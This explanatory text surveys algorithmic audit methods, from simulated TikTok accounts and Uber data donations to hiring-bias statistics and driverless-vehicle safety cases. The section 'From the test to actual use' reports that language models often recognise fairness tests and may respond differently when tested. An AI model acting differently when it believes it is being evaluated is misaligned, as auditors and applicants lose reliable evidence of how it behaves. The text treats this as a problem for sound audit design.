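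Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, used this method to check whether TikTok profiled minors for advertising, which the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) prohibits. In December 2025 they created pairs of accounts, one registered as aged 16 or 17 and the other as 20 or 21. The accounts in each pair had the same gender and interest (beauty, fitness or gaming), and both used a German internet connection. Each account spent a day searching for and liking videos on its topic, then an hour a day on TikTok for ten days. A language model judged whether each video matched the account's interest. The account watched matching videos to the end, liked and bookmarked them, and skipped the rest.

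The six accounts received 7,095 videos, and a second model classified 1,346 as advertising. Two researchers each checked 113 videos by hand and agreed with the model's category about 90% of the time. They dropped a fourth pair of accounts, with politics as their interest, because the model performed poorly on those videos and people also found them hard to classify.

TikTok might show beauty ads to an account set up with an interest in beauty simply because the platform has many such ads. To allow for this, the researchers compared each account with others of the same age but different interests. TikTok showed the 16-year-old beauty account 148 promotional videos from influencers and brands, of which 136 (92%) were about beauty. It showed the other minors' accounts 89 such videos, of which five (6%) were about beauty. This is strong evidence of personalisation, but not of a breach, because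 the DSA's ban covers only advertising that the platform is paid to promote.

Solarova and colleagues found no consistent profiling of minors in that paid advertising and concluded that TikTok complied. However, the three minors' accounts saw only 28 paid ads in total, too few to show that profiling was absent. Three of the gaming account's seven ads were about gaming, compared with two of the 21 shown to the other two accounts, which suggests profiling.

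Small technical choices affect whether a simulated user resembles a real one. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube's recommendations in Kyrgyzstan, ran its simulated users on computers inside the country. It used each simulated user only once so that one session could not influence the next.

An audit's results may not last. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat audits from more than three years earlier in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*. This took about nine person-months, partly because TikTok's website had changed. One earlier audit had found that following an account influenced the feed most, whereas the new one found that watching a video did. But when the researchers requested TikTok's data on their simulated users, they found that the recommender may have ignored likes and follows in some tests. The "follow" button did not seem to work on the website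 even for ordinary users. The researchers also reached completely different findings from the same data when they changed the measure.

Two of their precautions seem worth copying. They ran pairs of accounts that behaved identically, to measure how much two feeds differ by chance, and checked that the platform had registered the accounts' actions.

Simulated users are also simpler than people. The TikTok accounts were new and had one interest each, while a real teenager has several interests and perhaps years of history. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) tries to make simulated users more realistic by giving AI agents personas drawn from survey data. It then compares versions of the same persona, which should cancel out the agent's quirks, but only if they are the same in each version.

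The method can breach a platform's terms of service, and platforms may ban the accounts used for it. Solarova and colleagues relied on a provision of the Digital Services Act that they read as allowing such research into systemic risks.

### What the official platform audits examined

The DSA requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) uses four public reports from the first round, in 2024, to compare how auditors checked three duties. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its competitor KPMG audited TikTok.

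| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users control recommendations | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| Protect minors, including from profiled ads | Reported that the platform classified ages with "reasonable accuracy", without a method or figures | Accepted the age that users gave | Gave no opinion on the general duty, because of European Commission proceedings |
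| Keep sensitive data out of ad targeting | Checked that advertisers could not select sensitive categories | Noted that contracts made the data controller responsible | Tested whether the system blocked ads with banned keywords |

The auditors answered different questions about the same duties. Checking that a setting exists does not show that it changes the feed, and a keyword filter can miss advertisers who target the same people through their behaviour. TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted that they lacked evidence, while other platforms received positive conclusions based on evidence that was no stronger. A reader who compared only the verdicts could conclude that TikTok was less compliant, when its auditors may have been more candid. The confidential versions of the reports may describe more testing, and later audits may be better.

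Simulated users could directly test what the official auditors mostly inferred from settings and documents. *Beyond the Checkbox* proposes simulating minors and adults with the same interests. Each account would use a platform for up to an hour a day over perhaps 20 days. The auditor would count the ads that match each account's interests and could repeat the test after the platform makes a change. Simulated users can't examine a platform's security, governance or written policies, so Solarova and colleagues want them to supplement the official audits.

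Under their proposed decision rule, an auditor would infer profiling if minors did not see significantly fewer personalised ads than adults. But in a small test even a large difference may not be statistically significant, so the auditor could conclude that a platform profiles minors merely because there was too little data. Comparing minors with other minors who have different interests, as in the TikTok audit, is a more direct test.

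### Data that real users donate

UK and EU data protection law gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. An auditor can recruit users, help them request their data, remove names and other identifiers, and combine the files. *Does Ad-Free Mean Less Data Collection?* (2026) notes that researchers have already used such data to study ad targeting and recommendation algorithms.

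In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) used this approach to audit how Uber sets pay and allocates work. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that represents gig workers, and 258 UK drivers volunteered data on about 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Each driver's data typically arrived as 40 to 45 files, which the researchers had to interpret with help from drivers and Uber's guidance.

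Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare, first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced "dynamic" pricing in London, which sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers could not see what the passenger had paid, but the donated files showed it. In the year after the change, Uber's median share rose, and on some trips it reached 50%. Most drivers earned less per hour and spent more of their time waiting for work.

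The drivers helped choose the measures, which mattered because "pay per hour" depends on what counts as work. Uber counts the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. A UK employment tribunal also counted the time a driver spends logged in and waiting. The researchers found that hourly pay fell under both definitions.

Donated data come from the company's own systems, so they can reveal scores and payments that no outsider could observe. But volunteers may differ from other users, especially if they join through an organisation that campaigns on their behalf. Comparing data from before and after a change also can't separate its effects from those of everything else that happened that year, such as a rise in the number of drivers. An auditor can give a simulated account a different history, but can't rerun a real driver's year under the old prices.

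### Recorded decisions and the impact ratio

If the organisation cooperates, the auditor can calculate the impact ratio from its records. These should list everyone who entered the process, including those the system rejected, with each person's group and result.

Suppose a hiring screen passes 300 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women. The rates are 30% and 24%, and the impact ratio is 0.80, exactly four-fifths. That figure is complete if the auditor only wants to describe these 2,000 people. For a claim about how the screen treats applicants in general, they are a sample, and another 2,000 would have given a somewhat different ratio.

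A confidence interval shows how different it might be. The usual method works with the natural logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

√(1/240 − 1/1,000 + 1/300 − 1/1,000) ≈ 0.074.

The logarithm of 0.80 is −0.223. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives −0.369 and −0.078, which convert back to ratios of about 0.69 and 0.93, the limits of the 95% interval. With 100 people in each group and the same rates, the interval runs from about 0.51 to 1.27. The smaller sample is therefore compatible with a screen that passes women at about half the rate of men, and also with one that favours women.

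A screen that meets the four-fifths threshold may therefore still have a true ratio below 0.80. With 1,000 people per group, the screen just meets the threshold, but its true ratio could plausibly be 0.69. The whole interval lies below 1, which is good evidence that the screen selects women at a lower rate than men. To be confident that the true ratio is at least 0.80, an auditor would need to see about 276 women pass, a ratio of 0.92. With 100 people per group, 36 women would have to pass if 30 men did.

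The same caution applies to a failure. The screen in the earlier example passed 210 women and 300 men, a ratio of 0.70, and its interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.82. An auditor could be confident that women passed at a lower rate, but not quite that the true ratio was below four-fifths. A report should give the counts and the interval along with the verdict. (Checking individual decisions by hand raises separate questions about sample size.)

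### COMPAS and the choice of measure

The impact ratio does not measure whether decisions were correct. When records include what happened afterwards, auditors can also compare errors, but different measures of error can lead to opposite conclusions. The best-known example is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk label. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race, a property known as calibration. Both claims could be true because the overall rate of reoffending in the data (the base rate) was higher for Black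 defendants.

An invented example shows how this happens. Two groups have 1,000 defendants each, and a program labels everyone high or low risk:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| Reoffended, among those labelled high risk | 450 of 750 (60%) | 150 of 250 (60%) |
| Reoffended, among those labelled low risk | 50 of 250 (20%) | 150 of 750 (20%) |
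| Labelled high risk, among those who did not reoffend | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Labelled low risk, among those who reoffended | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

The labels are calibrated, since "high risk" means a 60% chance of reoffending in both groups. Yet a person in group A who would not reoffend is about four times as likely to get the high-risk label as one in the other group. The program could equalise these error rates by using a different cut-off for each group, but then "high risk" would mean a different chance of reoffending in each. When the groups reoffend at different rates, no program can have both calibrated labels and equal error rates unless it predicts perfectly.

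The auditor therefore has to decide which measure matters more, and can't settle that with statistics. A judge has reason to want a score to mean the same for everyone, while a defendant who would not reoffend has more reason to care about false alarms. The auditor also needs to scrutinize how reoffending is measured, because records usually count arrests or charges, which depend partly on where the police look.

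Hiring audits often can't get this far, because no record shows how the rejected applicants would have performed.

### An employment agency in Barcelona

In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026), of the auditing company Eticas, audited a whole hiring process through its records. Barcelona's public employment agency, Barcelona Activa, uses TalentClue, an outside company's search platform, to find candidates for employers. The audit covered about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

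The audit covered seven stages. An employer submitted a vacancy, and the agency assigned it to an analyst, who turned the requirements into filters and keywords. The analyst searched TalentClue for matching profiles and chose a shortlist from them. The employer then interviewed candidates and hired. The agency kept no record of the keywords, the people the search left out, or the reasons for shortlisting someone. It could not see how TalentClue ranked candidates, but it knew that analysts could filter them by sex and age.

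Overall, the results for women and men looked fair. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which implies an impact ratio of about 0.93. But clear gaps appeared at the shortlisting stage, mainly in better-paid and full-time jobs:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 a year | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| €15,000–€24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
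| Over €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

Among people aged 46 to 55, the agency shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men, so the women's rate was also less than four-fifths of the men's. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the matched candidates but only 14.6% of the shortlist.

Some gaps arose before shortlisting. The vacancies matched to women had an average minimum salary €1,147 lower than those matched to men, and women's vacancies paid less in 15 of 20 sectors. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce but did not appear in the data. The agency may have failed to reach them or excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

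Other results are less certain. The agency shortlisted 3.5% of non-binary candidates, compared with 11.9% of men, but the data contained only 285 non-binary entries. It also shortlisted 10.3% of Spanish candidates, 5.8% of candidates from other EU countries and 6.5% of those from outside the EU. Those figures are not adjusted for language skills or foreign qualifications, and 14.5% of records lacked a country of origin.

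The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18% to 9%, but halving both men's and women's rates would only have halved the gap. If there were roughly equal numbers of women and men each year, the impact ratio rose from about 0.69 to about 0.87, so women's relative position improved. The records do not show why, and Galdón-Clavell found no documented retraining of the system or deliberate attempt to correct it.

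The audit can't separate the effects of the candidate pool, TalentClue and the analysts. The data had no information on skills or experience, and 24% of records lacked the candidate's gender. The significance tests treated each record as independent, although one person could appear in many records, so the tests probably overstate how certain the results are. The audit still located problems that a check of overall hiring would have missed. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, does not require auditors to examine the rest of the hiring process.

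### From the test to actual use

Matched applications can identify what caused a decision, which records of real decisions like Barcelona's rarely do, but only under the conditions of the test. Those conditions may differ in an employer's product, which may give the same language model different instructions, add a cut-off score or pass the result to a recruiter.

The model may also respond differently because it is being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what a ranking of near-identical candidates was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, compared with 2% for the disguised rankings. Recent models often state that they may be in a test, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A good result in an obvious test is therefore weak evidence of how a model treats real applicants, and auditors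 also need evidence from the field.

To test a hiring screen, an auditor checks the employer's records of real decisions and, with the employer's permission, mixes disguised test applications into the live queue. If matched test applications show no effect of gender but the records show women passing at 70% of the men's rate, the auditor should look for differences between the two groups' real applications and between the tested and live configurations. Until then, the auditor can report both results but can't say what caused the gap.

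## Auditing machines that act in the physical world

An auditor can send an automated hiring screen thousands of invented applications without hurting anyone, but a failed test of a driverless taxi on a public street may injure a pedestrian. The most serious faults also occur too rarely for an auditor to wait for them. Auditors of cyberphysical systems therefore spend much of their time examining the manufacturer's argument that the machine is safe, and they test the points where that argument could fail.

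### One branch of a safety case

A safety case is a written version of this argument. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a vehicle engineering company, described a scheme in which manufacturers would submit a safety case report to the regulator. The report would describe the vehicles and their operation, and include the safety analysis, test results and evidence of sound safety management. It would also contain a "safety argument" explaining why all this evidence is enough to support the claims.

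A safety case has the shape of a tree. Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in the centre of one city, by day and night, in dry weather and moderate rain. These limits are the taxis' operational design domain. The top claim is that the taxis are acceptably safe there. Below it are narrower claims about junctions, cyclists, sensor failures and so on, each with its own evidence. One branch might concern a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van:

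| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On streets lined with parked vehicles, the taxi can stop for a pedestrian who steps out 11 metres ahead |
| Argument | The taxi keeps to 20 mph on these streets, starts braking within half a second, and then brakes hard enough to stop in time |
| Evidence | Speed logs from 50,000 trips; 2,000 simulated and 150 physical tests of how fast the taxi detects pedestrians; 60 braking tests on a track |
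| Assumption | The tyres grip the street as well as they gripped the track, and simulated pedestrians move like real ones |

An auditor can check the argument with arithmetic. At 20 mph the taxi covers 8.9 metres a second, so it travels 4.5 metres in the half second before it starts to brake. Its braking distance is its speed squared, divided by twice its deceleration. If the track tests showed a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, that distance is 5.7 metres, and the taxi stops after a total of 10.2 metres, with 0.8 metres to spare.

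### How an auditor attacks it

The auditor first compares the test conditions with those in the claim. Suppose the company ran all 60 braking tests on a dry track. On a wet street the deceleration might be only 4.5 metres per second squared, and the taxi would need 13.4 metres to stop. If a pedestrian stepped out 11 metres ahead, the taxi would hit them at about 10 mph. The claim would be false whenever it rained, even if all the test results were accurate. The company could slow the taxis to 17 mph on wet streets, which would restore the margin, or it could exclude rain from the operational design domain.

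Next, the auditor checks whether the evidence fully supports the claim. The argument depends on the taxi starting to brake within half a second almost every time, but the company may have reported only that it took 0.3 seconds on average. Even with that average, one reaction in 20 could take a full second, which would add 4.5 metres to the stopping distance.

Some weak links involve probabilities. Suppose the taxi's camera and its laser scanner each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and the safety case concludes that both will miss the same pedestrian only one time in a million. This is correct only if the two sensors fail independently. If 1% of pedestrians appear in heavy spray, and each sensor misses 5% of those, each sensor can still have an overall miss rate of one in 1,000, but both would miss the same pedestrian about 25 times in a million. An auditor should ask for the rate at which both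 sensors failed together, because the separate rates don't show how often the failures coincide.

A missing hazard is harder to find because the safety case contains nothing about it. The best approach is probably for the audit team to do some of its own hazard analysis before reading the company's, and then compare the two lists.

Hazard analysis is a structured search for ways a system could cause harm. Engineers can work up from a part, such as a sensor, by asking what would happen if it failed, or down from an accident by asking which combinations of events could cause it. They then rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation arises, and whether anyone could still prevent the harm, which no driver can do in a driverless taxi.

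Both approaches work best for accidents in which something breaks. System-theoretic process analysis, which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. Analysts take each command in the system and ask how it could be unsafe. A taxi's software might fail to order braking, order it when a lorry is close behind, order it too late, or release the brakes too soon. The analysts then look for what could cause each error, including wrong information from a person.

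An audit of a single vehicle can miss hazards that arise when many vehicles act at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit San Francisco. Waymo told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its taxis operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The taxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. A single request is harmless, but that day many taxis sent requests at once, answers came late, and some taxis stood still in traffic. An auditor who examined only how one taxi handles a dark signal would probably have approved the design.

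### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600, which the standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, gives criteria for assessing the safety case of an autonomous vehicle. The unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by a principal contributor to the standard and last updated in 2021, describes the two kinds of review the standard provides for. In a self-assessment, experts from the development team examine the technical substance of the safety case. An independent assessor then mainly audits whether the case is complete and whether each claim can be traced to its evidence.

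The assessor must be independent but can work for the company being assessed. The standard does not require the company to show the safety case to outsiders. The assessment report states how far the company has met the standard's requirements but not what the safety case contains, so a member of the public could not learn from it whether, for example, the braking tests took place on a dry track.

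This division of work is weak because the people who examine the technical substance most closely helped to develop the vehicle, while the independent assessor concentrates on completeness and traceability. A safety case could be complete and traceable but still rely on an average where it needs a worst case. A cautious company can ask its assessor to examine the technical substance as well, or hire an outside assessor.

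UL 4600 also sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no road test, so two companies could both conform while accepting different levels of risk. It omits these requirements because the technology changes quickly, and a standard that fixed a design or a test could soon be out of date. The contributor expected Underwriters Laboratories to revise the standard every year or two. Companies may use an older edition during a transition period, so an audit report should name the edition used.

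### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations' vehicle standards forum approved UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which also centre on the safety case. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. They have the same technical requirements but differ in legal force.

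Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the EU and Japan, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Once in force, it will bind the countries that apply it, and they will recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July 2026, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the expected date.

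Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a different group of countries, including the United States, China and Canada. All three voted for it, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), but it does not bind a country until that country writes it into its own law. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the law requires US safety standards to be specific and objective. The law firm Sidley predicts in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations.

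The main requirements are these:

| Requirement | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| Safety management system | Manage safety from development until after deployment, with periodic internal and external audits |
| Safety case | Submit claims, arguments and evidence that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk |
| Tests | Combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and show that the simulations are credible |
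| In-service reporting | Monitor the vehicles, report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year |
| Data recorder | Store safety data in a standard format and protect it from tampering |

Under Regulation No. 185, the approval authority reviews the safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that countries adopting the other text can assign this review to a designated assessor. Regulators also audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to see whether it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions, which gives them a chance to find missing hazards. If they doubt the evidence, they may demand a demonstration or more tests.

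The reporting duty and the recorder should help later auditors most. Manufacturers must report events including collisions, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and driving outside the operational design domain, according to a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones on Mondaq. Emergency manoeuvres are more common than collisions, so they can reveal a problem earlier. The manufacturer must also help investigators interpret the recorder's data. The framework assumes that a vehicle's software does not change how it drives by learning on the road, so auditors need not consider whether each taxi in a fleet has learned to drive differently.

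Neither text sets a numerical limit on risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The general standard is that the system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply this concept, and it does not favour any one approach. Manufacturers would therefore help write the criterion by which authorities judge them. Authorities can reject a poor explanation, but two authorities might reach different verdicts on similar vehicles.

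The UK government considered a standard stricter than "careful and competent" for its approval scheme but decided against proposing one. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), industry respondents objected that nobody had defined a higher standard or could measure one. However, people in the department's workshops found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous too. They usually described it in terms of behaviour, such as how a driver treats other road users, rather than crash statistics.

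The UN rules will probably change. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the international motoring federation FIA, calls them the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures and amendments to the audit provisions in October 2026. The recovery plan would be relevant to events like the San Francisco power cut.

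### TÜV SÜD's audits of Waymo

Waymo has already paid for voluntary audits of this kind. In November 2025 it announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had spent several months auditing Waymo's remote assistance programme and the programme through which Waymo builds and manages its safety case. TÜV SÜD had earlier reviewed Waymo's programme for police, firefighters and medical crews, which had trained more than 15,000 people by the end of 2024, as Waymo (2024) reported.

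For the safety case programme, TÜV SÜD reviewed Waymo's policies for creating claims, identifying evidence and managing the whole process, and interviewed employees to check whether they followed them. It assessed the programme against a best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, for assessing safety cases, and against ISO 15026-2, an international standard on the structure of assurance cases. It concluded that the programme met both.

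To assess remote assistance, the auditors examined the training and spent several days on site watching the work. They concluded that Waymo's policies and practices followed another AVSC best practice, which covers when and how to use remote assistance.

Waymo's announcement included these conclusions but not the audit reports. It did not include the number of interviews, the sample of evidence the auditors examined, or any weaknesses they found. Readers therefore have little basis for judging how much assurance the audits provide.

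The audits examined procedures, which do help. A company that traces every claim to its evidence is more likely to notice a missing test. But it could follow all its procedures and still approve a claim based only on braking tests from a dry track. To judge how well the vehicles drive, an auditor would have to examine the claims themselves, repeat some of the tests, and compare the safety case's predictions with what happened on the road. The criteria are also new, and Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledged that the industry had no consensus on how a company should build the case that its vehicles are ready.

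The remote assistance audit has a similar limit. About two months after the announcement, a remote worker gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. This doesn't contradict a finding that the training followed best practice, since trained people make mistakes. An error rate for remote workers would be more useful to a passenger, but the announcement didn't give one. Reading "independent audit of the safety case programme" as "independent finding that the taxis are safe" is an example of the expectations gap.

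### How many miles are enough

Counting accidents on real roads would be a more direct test than examining an argument. For deaths, however, the necessary distance is enormous.

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a fatal accident, and its true rate of deaths is r per mile. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate, the probability of seeing none is e^(−rn). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

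e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3.0, and r ≈ 3/n.

A million miles without a death therefore shows only that the rate is probably below three per million miles. The rate for American drivers in 2013 was far lower, at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, used that figure. Setting r to that rate gives n = 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

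Even 275 million miles without a death would show only that the fleet is probably no worse than human drivers. A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death. If one death occurred, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to show the same thing, and if two occurred, about 578 million. To estimate the fleet's death rate to within 20%, an auditor would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

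Waymo's driverless mileage, more than 220 million miles through March 2026, is approaching the first of these figures. If none of its crashes had been fatal, that distance would put the upper limit at about 1.36 deaths per 100 million miles, still above the human rate. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have about a 9% chance of covering that distance without a death. An auditor must also decide which deaths to count. The human figure includes deaths of blameless drivers and their passengers, so leaving out crashes that another driver caused would make the taxis look safer than they are.

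Less serious accidents happen more often, so they provide evidence much sooner. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would show a rate no higher than that. Published studies can therefore provide more evidence about injuries than about deaths. The Department for Transport cites Waymo's peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, which found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The 94% reduction that Waymo has since reported is based on about four times as many miles.

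These differences are large, and chance or a flawed comparison seems unlikely to explain all of them. An auditor would still check the human side of the comparison, because people often don't report minor crashes and city streets differ from the national average. Insurance claims offer a partly independent check. The department cites a study that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles, although Waymo supplied data for it too.

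The UN standard is also stricter than the benchmark in these studies. It refers to a competent and careful driver, whereas the studies mostly compare the taxis with ordinary drivers, some of whom are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo has also compared its software with a model of a driver who is never distracted or tired, which is closer to the UN standard. But that model depends on assumptions about how fast such a driver would react, and an auditor would have to examine those too.

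The 3/n calculation assumes that the system stays the same for the whole distance. No fleet will drive 275 million miles on one version of its software. An auditor must therefore argue that miles driven on earlier versions are still relevant, so the audit again depends on the safety case.

### How testers caught Volkswagen

Road measurements can also reveal that a machine performs well only during official tests. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure how much pollution American versions of diesel cars produced in ordinary driving. European diesels were much dirtier on the road than in the laboratory, but the group expected the American versions to be clean because the United States had stricter limits. It also expected them to serve as an example for Europe.

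The engineers tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. Regulators normally tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds. The engineers instead put portable instruments in the back of each car, ran a tube to the exhaust pipe and drove around Californian cities, on motorways and in the hills. They also drove the Passat from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, more than 2,400 miles.

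*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. These gases irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. The Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both cars had met the limit when tested on rollers in California's laboratory.

The BMW generally stayed at or below the limit on the road, except on a hilly route. If all three cars had failed, Volkswagen could have blamed the portable instruments or argued that no diesel could meet the limit in real traffic. The laboratory tests on the same two Volkswagens also made it unlikely that their pollution controls were broken.

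But the engineers did not have access to the engine software and could not say why the cars behaved differently. They had tested only three vehicles, and a high reading on the road did not by itself prove a violation, since the limit applied to the laboratory test. Regulators were able to get an explanation because they could withhold permission to sell new models.

That took more than a year. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 recalled cars to fix the problems. California's regulator then tested repaired cars and found that emissions were still too high. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software that recognised when a car was being officially tested. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software used signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on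 rollers. During a test the software ran the pollution controls fully, and at other times it reduced their effect. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

The regulators' laboratory measurements had been accurate, but the test was so predictable that software could recognise it. An auditor of a driverless taxi should therefore vary routes and times without telling the company, and compare the results with those from announced tests. A large gap would make the announced tests poor evidence of how the taxi drives for passengers, but it wouldn't prove deception, because the company may simply have tuned its software to familiar tests.

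### A plant's emergency shutdown

Audits of industrial controls use a numerical target for each safety function, which the rules for driverless vehicles lack. In a chemical plant, for example, a safety function might keep a tank from bursting under high pressure. A sensor measures the pressure, a controller compares it with a limit, and a valve cuts off the supply when the pressure exceeds that limit. The valve may stay open for years before it needs to close, and if it has rusted in place, nobody will notice until the pressure rises.

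Plants therefore carry out proof tests, in which technicians trigger the shutdown, or simulate the conditions for it, to find hidden failures. Suppose hidden failures occur at a rate of λ per year, and technicians test the system every T years and repair what they find. A failure can happen at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The average probability that the shutdown will fail when needed is then about λT/2. With one failure per 100 years and a test every year, that is 0.01 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.005, or one in 200.

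International standards for functional safety group these probabilities into safety integrity levels. Level 2 requires a probability of failure between one in 1,000 and one in 100, so the shutdown qualifies. If the plant tested the same equipment every four years to save money, the probability would rise to one in 50 and the system would drop to level 1.

The calculation tells an auditor which records to examine. One is the test procedure. Technicians may check the sensor and the controller but not close the valve, because closing it stops production. If the yearly test can find only 80% of hidden failures, the other 20% accumulate until someone replaces the equipment. Over 15 years, the average probability of failure would be

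(0.8 × 0.01 × 1 ÷ 2) + (0.2 × 0.01 × 15 ÷ 2) = 0.019,

or about one in 53. The plant's records would show a successful test every year, but the system would not meet level 2.

Auditors can also check the log of bypasses, which disable the shutdown during maintenance. A bypass of one week a year adds 7 ÷ 365, or 0.019, to the original 0.005 probability of failure. The total is about one in 41, again too high for level 2. Auditors can compare the log with the controller's own records and ask operators whether they ever leave a bypass on for longer.

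A functional safety assessment covers more than these calculations. IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems in the process industries, provides for assessments at several stages, from the hazard analysis to later modifications. It requires one before the hazard is first present in the plant. The assessment team must include at least one senior, competent person who did not work on the design. As with UL 4600, that person can be a company employee, though companies often bring in outsiders for dangerous plants.

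The numerical target covers random equipment failures, such as a stuck valve, but not design mistakes. If an engineer set the limit at a pressure higher than the tank can withstand, the shutdown would pass every proof test and the tank could still burst. To find that mistake, an assessor has to compare the limit with the tank's specifications and the original hazard analysis.

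## How many cases people need to check

A technician can test a plant's one shutdown valve every year, but a hiring screen may sort 100,000 applications in that time, which is too many for people to recheck. The auditor has to judge them all from a sample. How much the auditor can learn depends on how they chose the sample and how often reviewers recognise the errors in it.

### Choosing the cases

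In a simple random sample, every case has the same chance of selection, so the sample's error rate is a fair estimate of the error rate across all cases. The auditor can also calculate how far off that estimate might be. But the sample will include few cases from small groups. If 2,000 of the 100,000 applicants have foreign qualifications, a random sample of 1,000 will contain only about 20 of them.

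For a stratified sample, the auditor divides the cases into groups and draws at random from each. Suppose 2% of applicants have foreign qualifications, and the auditor draws 500 of them and 500 others. Reviewers find that the screen decided wrongly on 50 of the first group (10%) and 5 of the second (1%). A simple random sample of 1,000 would have included only about 20 applicants with foreign qualifications, leaving little chance of measuring that difference. To estimate the overall error rate, the auditor weights each group by its share of all applicants: 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.18%. Dividing the 55 errors by the 1,000 sampled cases would give 5.5%, which is far too high.

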